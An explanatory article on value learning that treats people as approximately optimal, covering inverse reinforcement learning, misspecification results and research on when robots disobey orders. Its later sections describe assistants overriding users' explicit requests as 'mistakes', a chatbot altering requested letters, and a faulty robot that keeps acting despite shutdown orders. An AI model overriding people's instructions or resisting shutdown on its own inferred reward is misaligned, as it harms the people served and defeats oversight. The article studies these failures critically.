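# Value learning that treats people as approximately optimal, and how it can impose rewards they do not hold

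## What does it mean to treat a person as approximately optimal?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they do, so that a machine can act on it. Most of its methods assume that people usually choose what is best by their own standards, and that when they don't, the mistake is random. Suppose a woman has driven home by the motorway on nine evenings, and her navigation assistant has inferred that she wants to get home fast. On the tenth evening, she asks for the river road. Because that road is slower, the assistant treats her request as a random mistake and keeps her on the motorway.

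The story is invented, but inferring drivers' preferences from the routes they take is an established practice. Google fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. In their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say this improved route quality by 16–24%, and they know of no larger published real-world use of the method. Google's system only recommends a route. In the story, the trouble starts when a machine acts on what it infers a person wants instead of what the person said they want.

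### Rewards, policies and the link between them

Researchers call the situation a person is in a *state* (this junction, six o'clock, half a tank of petrol) and something she can do there an *action*. A *reward function* gives each combination of state and action a number for how good it is for her. A *policy* specifies which action she takes in each state, or the probability that she takes each one. Because an action now changes what is possible later, researchers compare actions by their *value*, written Q, which is the immediate reward plus all the reward she can expect afterwards if she acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards discounted a little.

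In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and a computer searches for a good policy. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but it works badly for wiping a table or scrambling an egg, because nobody knows which numbers to write. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it.

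To infer rewards from behaviour, an algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption the *behavioural model* in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a complete behavioural model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms instead use one of three simple models.

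The strictest assumption is *optimality*, which means that the person only ever takes an action of the highest value. It is brittle because a single choice can rule out rewards that fit all the others. If the driver takes the motorway nine times and the river road once from the same junction, the only rewards that still fit are those that make the two roads exactly equally good.

*Boltzmann rationality* loosens this. The person can take any action, but the probability of each rises exponentially with its value:

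P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action b open to her in state s.

The number β, the *rationality parameter*, sets how strongly she favors higher-value actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she becomes optimal. With only two actions, the probability that she takes the better one depends only on β times the gap between their values, as follows.

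| Gap in value | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% | 55% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

Reading down a column shows that the formula assumes people make mistakes often when they lose little reward by it, and rarely when they lose a lot. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. In practice, an engineer often just picks a value for β, which the roboticist Anca Dragan calls a "hacky hyperparameter" in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*.

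The remaining standard model is *maximum causal entropy*, in which the person maximises her expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for the entropy (randomness) of her behaviour. The solution has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but it values actions differently. A Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as if she would act perfectly afterwards, whereas under maximum causal entropy the rating also allows for the randomness of her later choices. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a train journey in which a route with several changes is slightly faster than the direct train, unless the traveller misses a connection. An optimal traveller takes the faster route, while someone prone to mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that reasoning.

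The two noisy models can make different predictions even in simple cases. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road and fork later. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either branch at the first junction, so the lone route gets 50% of the trips and the other two get 25% each. Under the maximum entropy model, each route gets a third. "Approximately optimal" can therefore mean several different assumptions, and an engineer has to choose one before inferring anything from the data.

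### From choices to a reward

With a behavioural model in hand, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule. One starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward R before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choices:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choice 1 | R) × P(choice 2 | R) × …

The result is the *posterior*, a new probability for each candidate.

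In a simple version of the driver example, the assistant considers only two candidate rewards. The motorway is better for the driver by 1 under the first, and the river road is better by 1 under the second. The assistant starts with even odds between them, and β is 1. She chooses the motorway on a given evening with probability 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second, so each evening she chooses it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. After nine such evenings, the odds are about 8,100 to 1. She then asks for the river road. If the assistant treats this request as a tenth choice under the same formula, the odds fall by the same factor, to about 3,000 to 1. The request counts as only one observation among ten, so the assistant remains more than 99.9% sure that the motorway is better for her.

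Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) sets out this procedure and proves that a system minimises the expected loss from following the wrong policy by acting optimally for the average of the rewards in the posterior. In the example, that average favours the motorway by almost the full 1.

Multiplying the probabilities together is valid only under two conditions, which Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly. The person must be trying to maximise one reward throughout, and her policy must not change with time or with what has happened to her before. Her mistakes are then independent of one another, and with enough data they average out.

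The same formula applies when the evidence is a comparison. Show a person two options, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), and the Boltzmann rule becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))).

Statisticians call this the *Bradley–Terry model*, and it is the usual basis for training chatbots on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, to make those marks as probable as possible under the formula, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They normally leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the scale of the scores absorb the difference. Under the formula, a rater's preference for the lower-scoring answer counts as a mistake.

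*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many kinds of human behaviour can be modelled this way, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and a push on a robot's arm. In each case, the researcher identifies the options the person had and treats what she did as a noisy choice among them. The same applies to pressing the off switch. The options are to stop the robot or let it carry on, and the press is evidence that carrying on had the lower reward. That evidence is strong if β is high, but the press could still be a mistake, so a robot built this way weighs it along with everything else it has seen.

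### Why the assumption is attractive

Part of the appeal is that the calculations are manageable. Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential form because it fits the idea that people favour better actions and is "easy to reason with". Their method explores the posterior by comparing two candidate rewards at a time, so a constant that is very hard to compute cancels out. In the maximum entropy version, when each action has only one possible outcome, the fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

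Records of human behaviour are also messy, and methods that assume perfect behaviour handle them badly. Ziebart and colleagues point out that an earlier technique, maximum margin planning, requires a reward that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than any alternative. When the behaviour is imperfect, there is often no such reward, but a noisy model can always be fitted. Jeon and colleagues add a more principled defence. They argue that if we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available, the Boltzmann formula is the least committal guess about how she chooses. A larger distance corresponds to a lower β.

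The most important attraction, though, is that a system can do better than the person it learned from. A system that infers a driver's reward, instead of copying her actions, can avoid her wrong turns and plan routes on roads she has never driven. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) demonstrated this gain on a simulated helicopter in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They took a controller that hovers optimally, added noise to its actions, and recorded five short flights. They then inferred a goal from these flights and computed the best controller for it. Measured by the original controller's objective, the new controller was always at least as good as the noisy flights, and often better. A maximum margin method trained on the same flights did poorly.

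That is a fair test of the mathematics but an easy test of the assumption, because the researchers built the demonstrator to be an optimal controller plus random noise. With a human driver, the system tries to improve on the demonstration by overruling some of the driver's actions as unintended. Whether the result is an improvement depends on whether those actions really were slips.

How much it matters if the inferred reward is wrong also depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate point out that if the aim is only to imitate someone, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the one she holds, so long as it leads to the right behaviour, but that it matters a great deal if the aim is to act on her behalf.

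### Where the assumption came from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the field's first algorithms, which assumed "observed, optimal behavior". Their main concern was that many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything a person might do. They therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead inferred a posterior distribution over rewards and allowed the expert to make mistakes. On simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where the agents had learned imperfectly or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's.

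A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to real people. They collected satellite-positioning records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They used a fifth of the usable trips to learn how the drivers weighed factors such as road type, speed and turns, and tested the result on the rest. The predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77–78% for the Boltzmann-rational model and 72% for a model that only minimised travel time. They fitted one reward for all 25 drivers, which they called the drivers' "collective utility function". The 2010 paper with the helicopter then extended the method to settings where chance events unfold as the person acts.

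Economists had already reached the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's work in 1973 and Rust's own in 1987. In these models, the person always picks the option that is best for her, but the researcher can't see everything that makes an option good to her that day and treats the unseen part as a random shock. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, her choices follow the exponential rule from the researcher's point of view.

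In one account, a person's behaviour is partly random, and in the other, the person is right every time for reasons nobody recorded. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a proof that the economists' model and the maximum entropy model, suitably scaled, predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. This is harmless when forecasting the driver's next trip, but it matters when deciding whether to honour her request, because the river road may be a slip on one account and is what she wants on the other.

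Few researchers take the assumption literally, and Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human behaviour and behaviour generated from the standard models. The assumption can fail in two ways. First, people's errors may be systematic, so more data does not cancel them out. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew the opening hours would infer that she wanted a walk. Second, there may be no single reward behind the choices. The 25 taxi drivers may have wanted different things, and the woman on the motorway may want to be home fast on most evenings and to see the river on this one.

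## What goes wrong in the inferred reward when the assumption is false?

When people's errors are systematic, more data can increase confidence in a wrong conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans showed this in a 2017 essay, using procrastination as an example.

### Nine days of procrastination

An imaginary subject, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or relax. Working gives her a reward of −1. Finishing by the deadline gives her a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The algorithm is given the reward for working and has to infer R, which measures how much she cares about the paper. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

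An optimal person would never do this. She would start on the first day if R were greater than 1, because waiting gains her nothing, and would never start if R were smaller. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with their "Optimal" model, which assumes that choices are optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days in which Alice relaxes, the model assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her.

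The Boltzmann formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the confidence grows. Someone who wants to write the paper is almost indifferent between starting today and starting tomorrow, so she waits on any given day with a probability of about 1/2, and six days in a row with a probability of about 1/64. Someone who doesn't want to write it, and who rarely makes mistakes, waits nearly every day. Each further day of waiting therefore roughly doubles the odds that Alice doesn't want to write the paper.

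Then she writes the paper, and the estimate of R, which had been wrong with high confidence for several days, jumps back to about where it was before the first day. The model now fits the whole sequence as noise, with a very low β, and choices that are nearly random carry almost no information about what she wants.

Steinhardt and Evans compared this with a model that also allows Alice to be a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who divides any reward, positive or negative, that lies t days ahead by 1 + kt, where k measures her impatience. Suppose k is 1, doing the work is worth −1 to her, the paper is worth 5, and the reward for it arrives three days after she does the work. Working today is then worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5, so she puts it off. The same calculation makes her put it off each day until the last, when the choice is between 0.25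 and nothing, and she writes the paper. She delays even though she values the paper five times as much as she dislikes the work. Because the second model allows for this kind of delay, it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

### False beliefs and long plans

A person can also choose sensibly based on a false belief, like the walker who arrives at a closed café. Steinhardt and Evans add the case of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects. Each explanation fits what she did but implies a different reward. Similarly, an algorithm that sees only keystrokes may infer that someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them wants to reset them. Conversely, if a person knows more than the algorithm assumes, her good plan can look irrational.

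Long plans can also lead an algorithm to infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her plan could reach 100%, but even minor errors about how the work leads to the goal could pull it below 99%. An algorithm designed only to predict her actions would then select the model in which she enjoys boring work.

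In this example, the system confuses reward with value. The boring work has low reward but high value because of what it leads to, and the system attributes the goal's reward to the work itself. This mistake is easy to make with the available data. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online records may show a student reading course notes on most days, but are less likely to show her passing the exam and getting an internship as a result.

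Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that a closer look at how she studies would reveal the goal, because the right explanation would predict the details better. But they don't think it is safe to rely on this. They note that linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a chain of words had predicted it better than models built around trees. The neural networks that have since replaced those models also predict text without a built-in grammar.

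### Which errors are harmless?

These examples show that the inference can fail. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a person can depart from the assumed model before it does, for each of the three standard behavioural models.

They suppose that the person has a true reward R\* and turns it into behaviour by some process g, while the system assumes a process f. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward R′ that would produce the observed behaviour if f were correct, so that f(R′) = g(R\*). The assumed model f is *robust* to g if every reward the system could reach in this way is equivalent to the true one. (They also require that f gives the right answer when it is true, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.)

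"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The results depend on which definition one uses.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is true) |
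| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action is possible and the best ones are the likeliest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight α |

The Boltzmann model can still work when a person's mistakes don't follow its exponential curve, or any particular curve, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because for eight days she relaxes when the best action is to start work.

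Even when the inferred reward gives the right optimal policy, it can rank the other options wrongly. Suppose a driver takes her best route on 80% of her trips. On 15% she takes a slow road out of habit, and on the remaining 5% a faster one that she doesn't know well. A Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best route but ranks the slow road above the faster one because she takes it more often. If roadworks then close the best route, a system using this reward will choose the slow road for her.

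### From value back to reward

Behaviour reflects value, which includes expected future rewards, so an algorithm has to subtract their contribution to recover the immediate reward. This requires information about how heavily the person discounts later rewards and what she expects her actions to lead to.

Suppose a woman has a *discount factor* of 0.5, so each step of delay halves what a reward is worth to her now. She can have a prize worth 1 immediately or a prize worth 3 in two steps. The later prize is worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to her now, so she takes the smaller one. A system that assumes her discount factor is 0.9 calculates that a later prize worth x is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × x = 0.81x to her now. Since she turned it down, the system infers that 0.81x is less than 1, so the later prize must be worth less than about 1.23, when it is really worth 3.

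The inference still fails if her choices are noisy. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational, and the system knows her β and knows that the immediate prize is worth 1. With unlimited data, it will find the x that exactly reproduces how often she picks each prize. That requires 0.81x = 0.75, so x is about 0.93. Despite fitting her choices, this reward ranks the two prizes the wrong way round. If she could have either prize today, she would want the one worth 3, but the system would pick the one worth 1 for her.

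Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is guaranteed to yield a reward with even the right optimal policies if it assumes the wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They expect the same of most other natural models. They find the result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so researchers can't just look up the correct value.

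The same result covers the *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new situations. Suppose the driver's motorway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed, while the river road always takes 30. She believes the motorway is jammed half the time, so she expects it to take 40 minutes and chooses the river road. In fact it is jammed on one evening in twenty, so it takes 22 minutes on average. A system that assumes she knows this will infer that driving by the river is worth at least eight extra minutes to her, when she may not care about the river at all.

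### How large can the error be?

The 2023 analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. It suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct policies, but its 2024 follow-up proved that this is not guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are exact opposites. They remove the parts of each reward that have no effect on how it ranks policies, rescale what remains to the same size, and compare the results. They prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as very large. A small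 error in the dynamics can do the same. A wrong β adds nothing to the distance, because it only rescales the reward.

This happens because a change to the reward called *potential shaping* doesn't affect behaviour. It assigns any number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole sequence of moves, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting point. Someone with discount factor γ therefore behaves exactly as before, and a system that assumes γ cannot detect the change. But if her real discount factor is γ′, the additions don't fully cancel, and an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) remains for arriving at s′. If γ = 0.91, γ′ = 0.90 and Φ(s′) = 10,000, this spurious reward is 100, even though the discount factors differ by only 0.01.

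Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Suppose someone chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of the time in the system's sample. The system infers that she prefers B, which is the largest possible error on this scale. The error does her almost no harm if her preference is weak but could harm her a lot if it is strong, and her choices alone don't show which it is.

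These are worst-case results, and a typical error may be much smaller. A reasonable prior would make a Φ of 10,000 very unlikely. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering fewer possible rewards could rule out some of the bad cases, provided that the true reward is still allowed. For instance, if only one step in the problem carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate's longer treatment also reports that Chan and colleagues found in experiments in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Hong and colleagues have proved bounds on the error under stronger assumptions. A slightly wrong model may well give a roughly right reward, but we can't assume it will without knowing more about the person and the problem.

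### Options the person never had

An algorithm also has to assume what else a person could have done. Steinhardt and Evans warned that if a system wrongly believes someone could have taken an action, it may infer that she strongly values not taking it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this error using the framework of Jeon and colleagues, which treats human input as a noisy choice from a set of options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A duller packet beside it is cheaper and contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

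The researchers tested this effect in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, each with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to her. A simulated robot used this path to infer the rewards she assigned to lava and to each extra step, then chose its own path based on those rewards. They measured how much reward the robot lost by misjudging her options, compared with a robot that knew them. A negative loss means the misjudgement happened to help.

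| Paths the robot thinks she could have chosen | Was the best path available to her? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to what it did. The high average in the bottom row comes from rare but very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person's best available choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one case she had only two terrible paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared her path with shorter and safer ones that she could not have taken, and inferred that she wanted to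 walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's real options with the robot's assumed ones turns a loss into an equal gain, provided that she would pick the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is exactly zero, though any particular robot may still be in the arrangement that produces a loss.

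Most of these sets of options were chosen at random, but people don't overlook options at random. Another test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as "end", while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. One path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so she never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot inferred that she had deliberately rejected the safer path, and lost 0.666 as a result.

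Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But it doesn't make the robot safe. The robot in the supermarket goes wrong because it assumes that the shopper had an option she never noticed.

### Imperfect teachers in two 2026 studies

More recent work has found conditions under which the damage stays limited. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a system that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to learn a reward that works in all of them. Their main analysis assumes that the expert fits the system's model. In an appendix, they consider an expert who behaves as the model predicts but for a slightly different reward, like someone who slightly misunderstands the purpose of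 the task.

They prove an upper limit on the loss from acting on the inferred reward. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other is proportional to the loss that the expert's own mistake causes her, and, as they put it, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." This result is much more reassuring than the 2024 theorems, because a small mistake by the expert leads to a small loss.

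The two results are compatible because Villin and colleagues assume more. They limit the size of the rewards and assume that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Alice doesn't meet the second condition, because no reward close to hers would make a noisily optimal person reliably relax for eight days and then reliably work on the ninth. Villin and colleagues also experimented only with experts who fit the model, so the guarantee for mistaken experts remains theoretical.

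Villin and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about β than Skalse and Abate, who found a wrong β harmless because they looked only at how the reward ranks policies. Villin and colleagues count some randomness as part of the expert's goal, so the scale of the reward matters too. If the expert is noisier or more careful than the system assumes, the upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so doubling the error quadruples the bound.

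In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moments at which a supervisor stops the machine, with a separate formula linking each kind of feedback to the reward. They tested this method by simulating all the feedback in small gridworlds and making some of it far worse than the system assumed. For comparisons, the system assumed a β of 5, while the simulated person had a β of 0.01, which is close to tossing a coin. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated supervisor much less ready to press stop.

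The system that learned from all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were corrupted. Systems that learned from only one kind sometimes fell to a tenth of theirs. But corrupting the demonstrations cut the combined system's performance to between 38% and 50% of normal, about as much as corrupting all four kinds at once.

This is surprising because the system had just one demonstration in each gridworld, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. A likely explanation is that it assumed a β of 10 for the demonstration when the true value was 0.1. It would then have treated almost every random step as a deliberate choice and given this one path far too much weight. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless applies to unlimited data of a single kind. When data are scarce, or when a system has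 to weigh different kinds of evidence, overestimating β makes it treat noise as evidence about the reward.

Most of these corruptions were random noise, and other feedback can compensate for noise in one source. Baur and colleagues leave the systematic biases of real people to future work. These biases may be harder to correct because one false belief can affect every kind of feedback. A driver who wrongly thinks that the motorway is usually jammed will take the river road herself, prefer it in a comparison, give the motorway route a low rating, and stop the car when it heads for the motorway. All four kinds of feedback would then wrongly suggest that she likes the river.

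## When would such a system override the person?

If an assistant wrongly infers that a driver likes the river, it does her no harm as long as it still takes the road she asks for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a robot that treats its owner as approximately optimal will disobey her, and when she is better off if it does.

### Orders as evidence

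In their model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders one of the available actions, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. Both are working towards the same reward, but only she knows what it is. Each action has a list of features, such as the minutes a route takes and the toll it costs, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

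The robot can see the features φ but not the weights θ. It assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational and treats every order, including the latest, as noisy evidence about the weights. It then takes whichever action scores highest under its estimate. No separate rule makes it obey, so it follows an order only if the ordered action scores highest.

To keep the analysis simple, Milli and colleagues mostly assume that what the robot does in one round has no effect on the next. They define *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows its owner's order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the average reward from what the robot does minus the average reward from what the owner ordered. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can only improve on its owner's orders by sometimes disobeying them.

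### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

Suppose the robot's model of the person is correct. The robot then earns the most reward by acting on the average of the weights in its posterior. Since it could always choose to obey, it never does worse, on average, than a robot that obeys blindly. Milli and colleagues prove that the two robots behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

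If the person never makes a mistake, each order rules out all the reward weights under which some other action would have been better. The remaining weights may differ greatly, but the action she last ordered is best under each of them and under their average, so the best robot obeys.

If she does make mistakes, her orders still carry information, and over many rounds the robot's estimate approaches the true weights, provided its prior didn't rule them out. By then it can tell which of her orders are mistakes and earns more by not following them, so a robot that always obeys can't be the best one.

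If a robot is designed to best serve people who are approximately optimal, making only occasional random mistakes, it will therefore disobey them, even though no one programmed it to. As the robot learns what a person wants, it obeys her less, until it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. The less reliable she is, the more reward the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

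The simulations in the paper show this pattern. In each round the person had 10 actions to choose from, each with 10 features. The researchers drew the features and the weights at random from a normal distribution and set β to 0.5. The robot used no prior and relied on the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, meaning the weights that make the orders so far most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum possible, while its obedience declined.

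The navigation assistant from the first section, for example, started with even odds and gives every choice the same weight, so it takes whichever road its user has chosen more often. After two evenings on the motorway, it will refuse her first request for the river road. After nine, she would have to ask for the river road ten times before the assistant chose it. The assistant calculates that each refusal benefits her, but if the river road is worth 1 more to her that evening, the refusal leaves her 1 worse off. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports that some chatbots withhold or alter a letter when the request contradicts the earlier conversation.

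### When the model leaves something out

The guarantee that disobedience benefits the person holds only if the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models were wrong because they included too many or too few features.

Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct list. They still did better than blindly obedient robots, and eventually reached the same maximum advantage as robots with the correct list, because the correct weights were among those they considered. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

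A small example in the paper helps explain why. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the weights θ₁ and θ₂ give them rewards of −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best if the weights sum to a positive number, and the first is best if the sum is negative. The middle action is never the single best choice, and it ties with the other two only when the sum is zero. A robot that looks for the best action therefore never has a reason to follow an order for the middle one.

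Suppose the three actions are ways of making coffee, with less milk and sugar than usual, the usual amount, or more. The robot assumes that each extra measure of milk or sugar changes the value of the coffee by a fixed amount. Its owner orders the usual coffee 99 times and the sweeter, milkier one once. Under the Boltzmann formula, the best explanation for the 99 orders is that she doesn't care which coffee she gets and picks at random. The other order shifts the estimate very slightly towards more milk and sugar, so the robot makes the sweeter coffee every time. It could rank the usual coffee highest if it also had a feature for how far a coffee is from the usual one, and gave that feature a negative weight.

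The fewer features a robot has, the more options fall into this middle position. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so a robot facing ten actions could never follow an order for the other eight. With nine or more features, any of ten randomly generated actions will be best under some set of weights. Because extra features give the robot more ways to interpret an order as sensible, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many. This helps only if the longer list includes the features that matter. An assistant with a hundred features describing the road surface will still misread the driver if none of them records the view.

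A model can also have the right features but an error in its reward function. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, took the same kind of model and added a one-in-ten chance that a programmer had got a sign wrong in that function. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky action's value, and the robot can learn it from her orders. But a robot with the sign error scores the bad outcome as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders and whatever it learns from her.

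The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. Since she can gain at most 2 in any other case, she should expect to lose overall, whatever orders she gives. Letting her order the robot to shut down after it has started doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that continuing is better. The proof that disobedience never hurts on average assumed that the robot's posterior was correct, and a robot with a sign error cannot detect that its posterior is wrong.

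### A wrong estimate of how often people slip

Being wrong about β is less harmful, at least for some robots. Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so a maximum-likelihood robot that assumes a β twice as high as the true one will estimate weights half as large. Halving the weights doesn't change which action has the highest score, so the robot does exactly what it would have done with the correct β.

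The Bayesian robot, which performs best when the model is correct, doesn't have this protection. It weighs orders against its prior, and β determines how much each order counts. Suppose the navigation assistant starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the motorway is better for the driver, and she asks for the river road every evening. The number of requests needed to change the assistant's estimate depends heavily on β.

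| β the assistant assumes | Requests needed before it takes the river road |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 24 |

A maximum-likelihood assistant would take the river road on the first evening at any of these values, because it has no prior that could outweigh her request. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action, provided the size of the weights is suitably limited. A Bayesian robot may refuse the first order. They conclude that the theoretically optimal robot may be the wrong one to build, because a cruder method defers to people at the start and is less sensitive to one kind of error.

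However, this protection covers only the system's mistakes about how often a person slips, not about the kind of slips she makes. A maximum-likelihood system that watched the procrastinator from the previous section would still conclude that she didn't care about her paper, whatever β it assumed. And once a maximum-likelihood assistant has seen nine evenings on the motorway, it overrides the driver just as the Bayesian one does.

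### A trial period of obedience

The simpler of the two precautions Milli and colleagues suggest is for the robot to obey every order for a fixed number of rounds before it starts acting on its own estimate. Because the period is finite, it doesn't reduce the advantage the robot eventually reaches.

The robot can also use this period to check whether it has the right features. For each order, it works out what the maximum-likelihood robot would have done if that had been the only order it received. With the right features, the maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, some features are probably missing, and the robot follows orders from then on. In the simulations, with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

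The check is good at catching a robot that is missing many features, but it can overlook a smaller gap. With ten random actions, nine features are enough to make any single order look like the best action, so a robot that lacks one of the ten relevant features will pass. The check also considers each order separately, so it doesn't detect when the explanations for different orders conflict. For example, a liking for fast roads explains the driver's trips on the motorway, and a liking for slow roads explains her request for the river.

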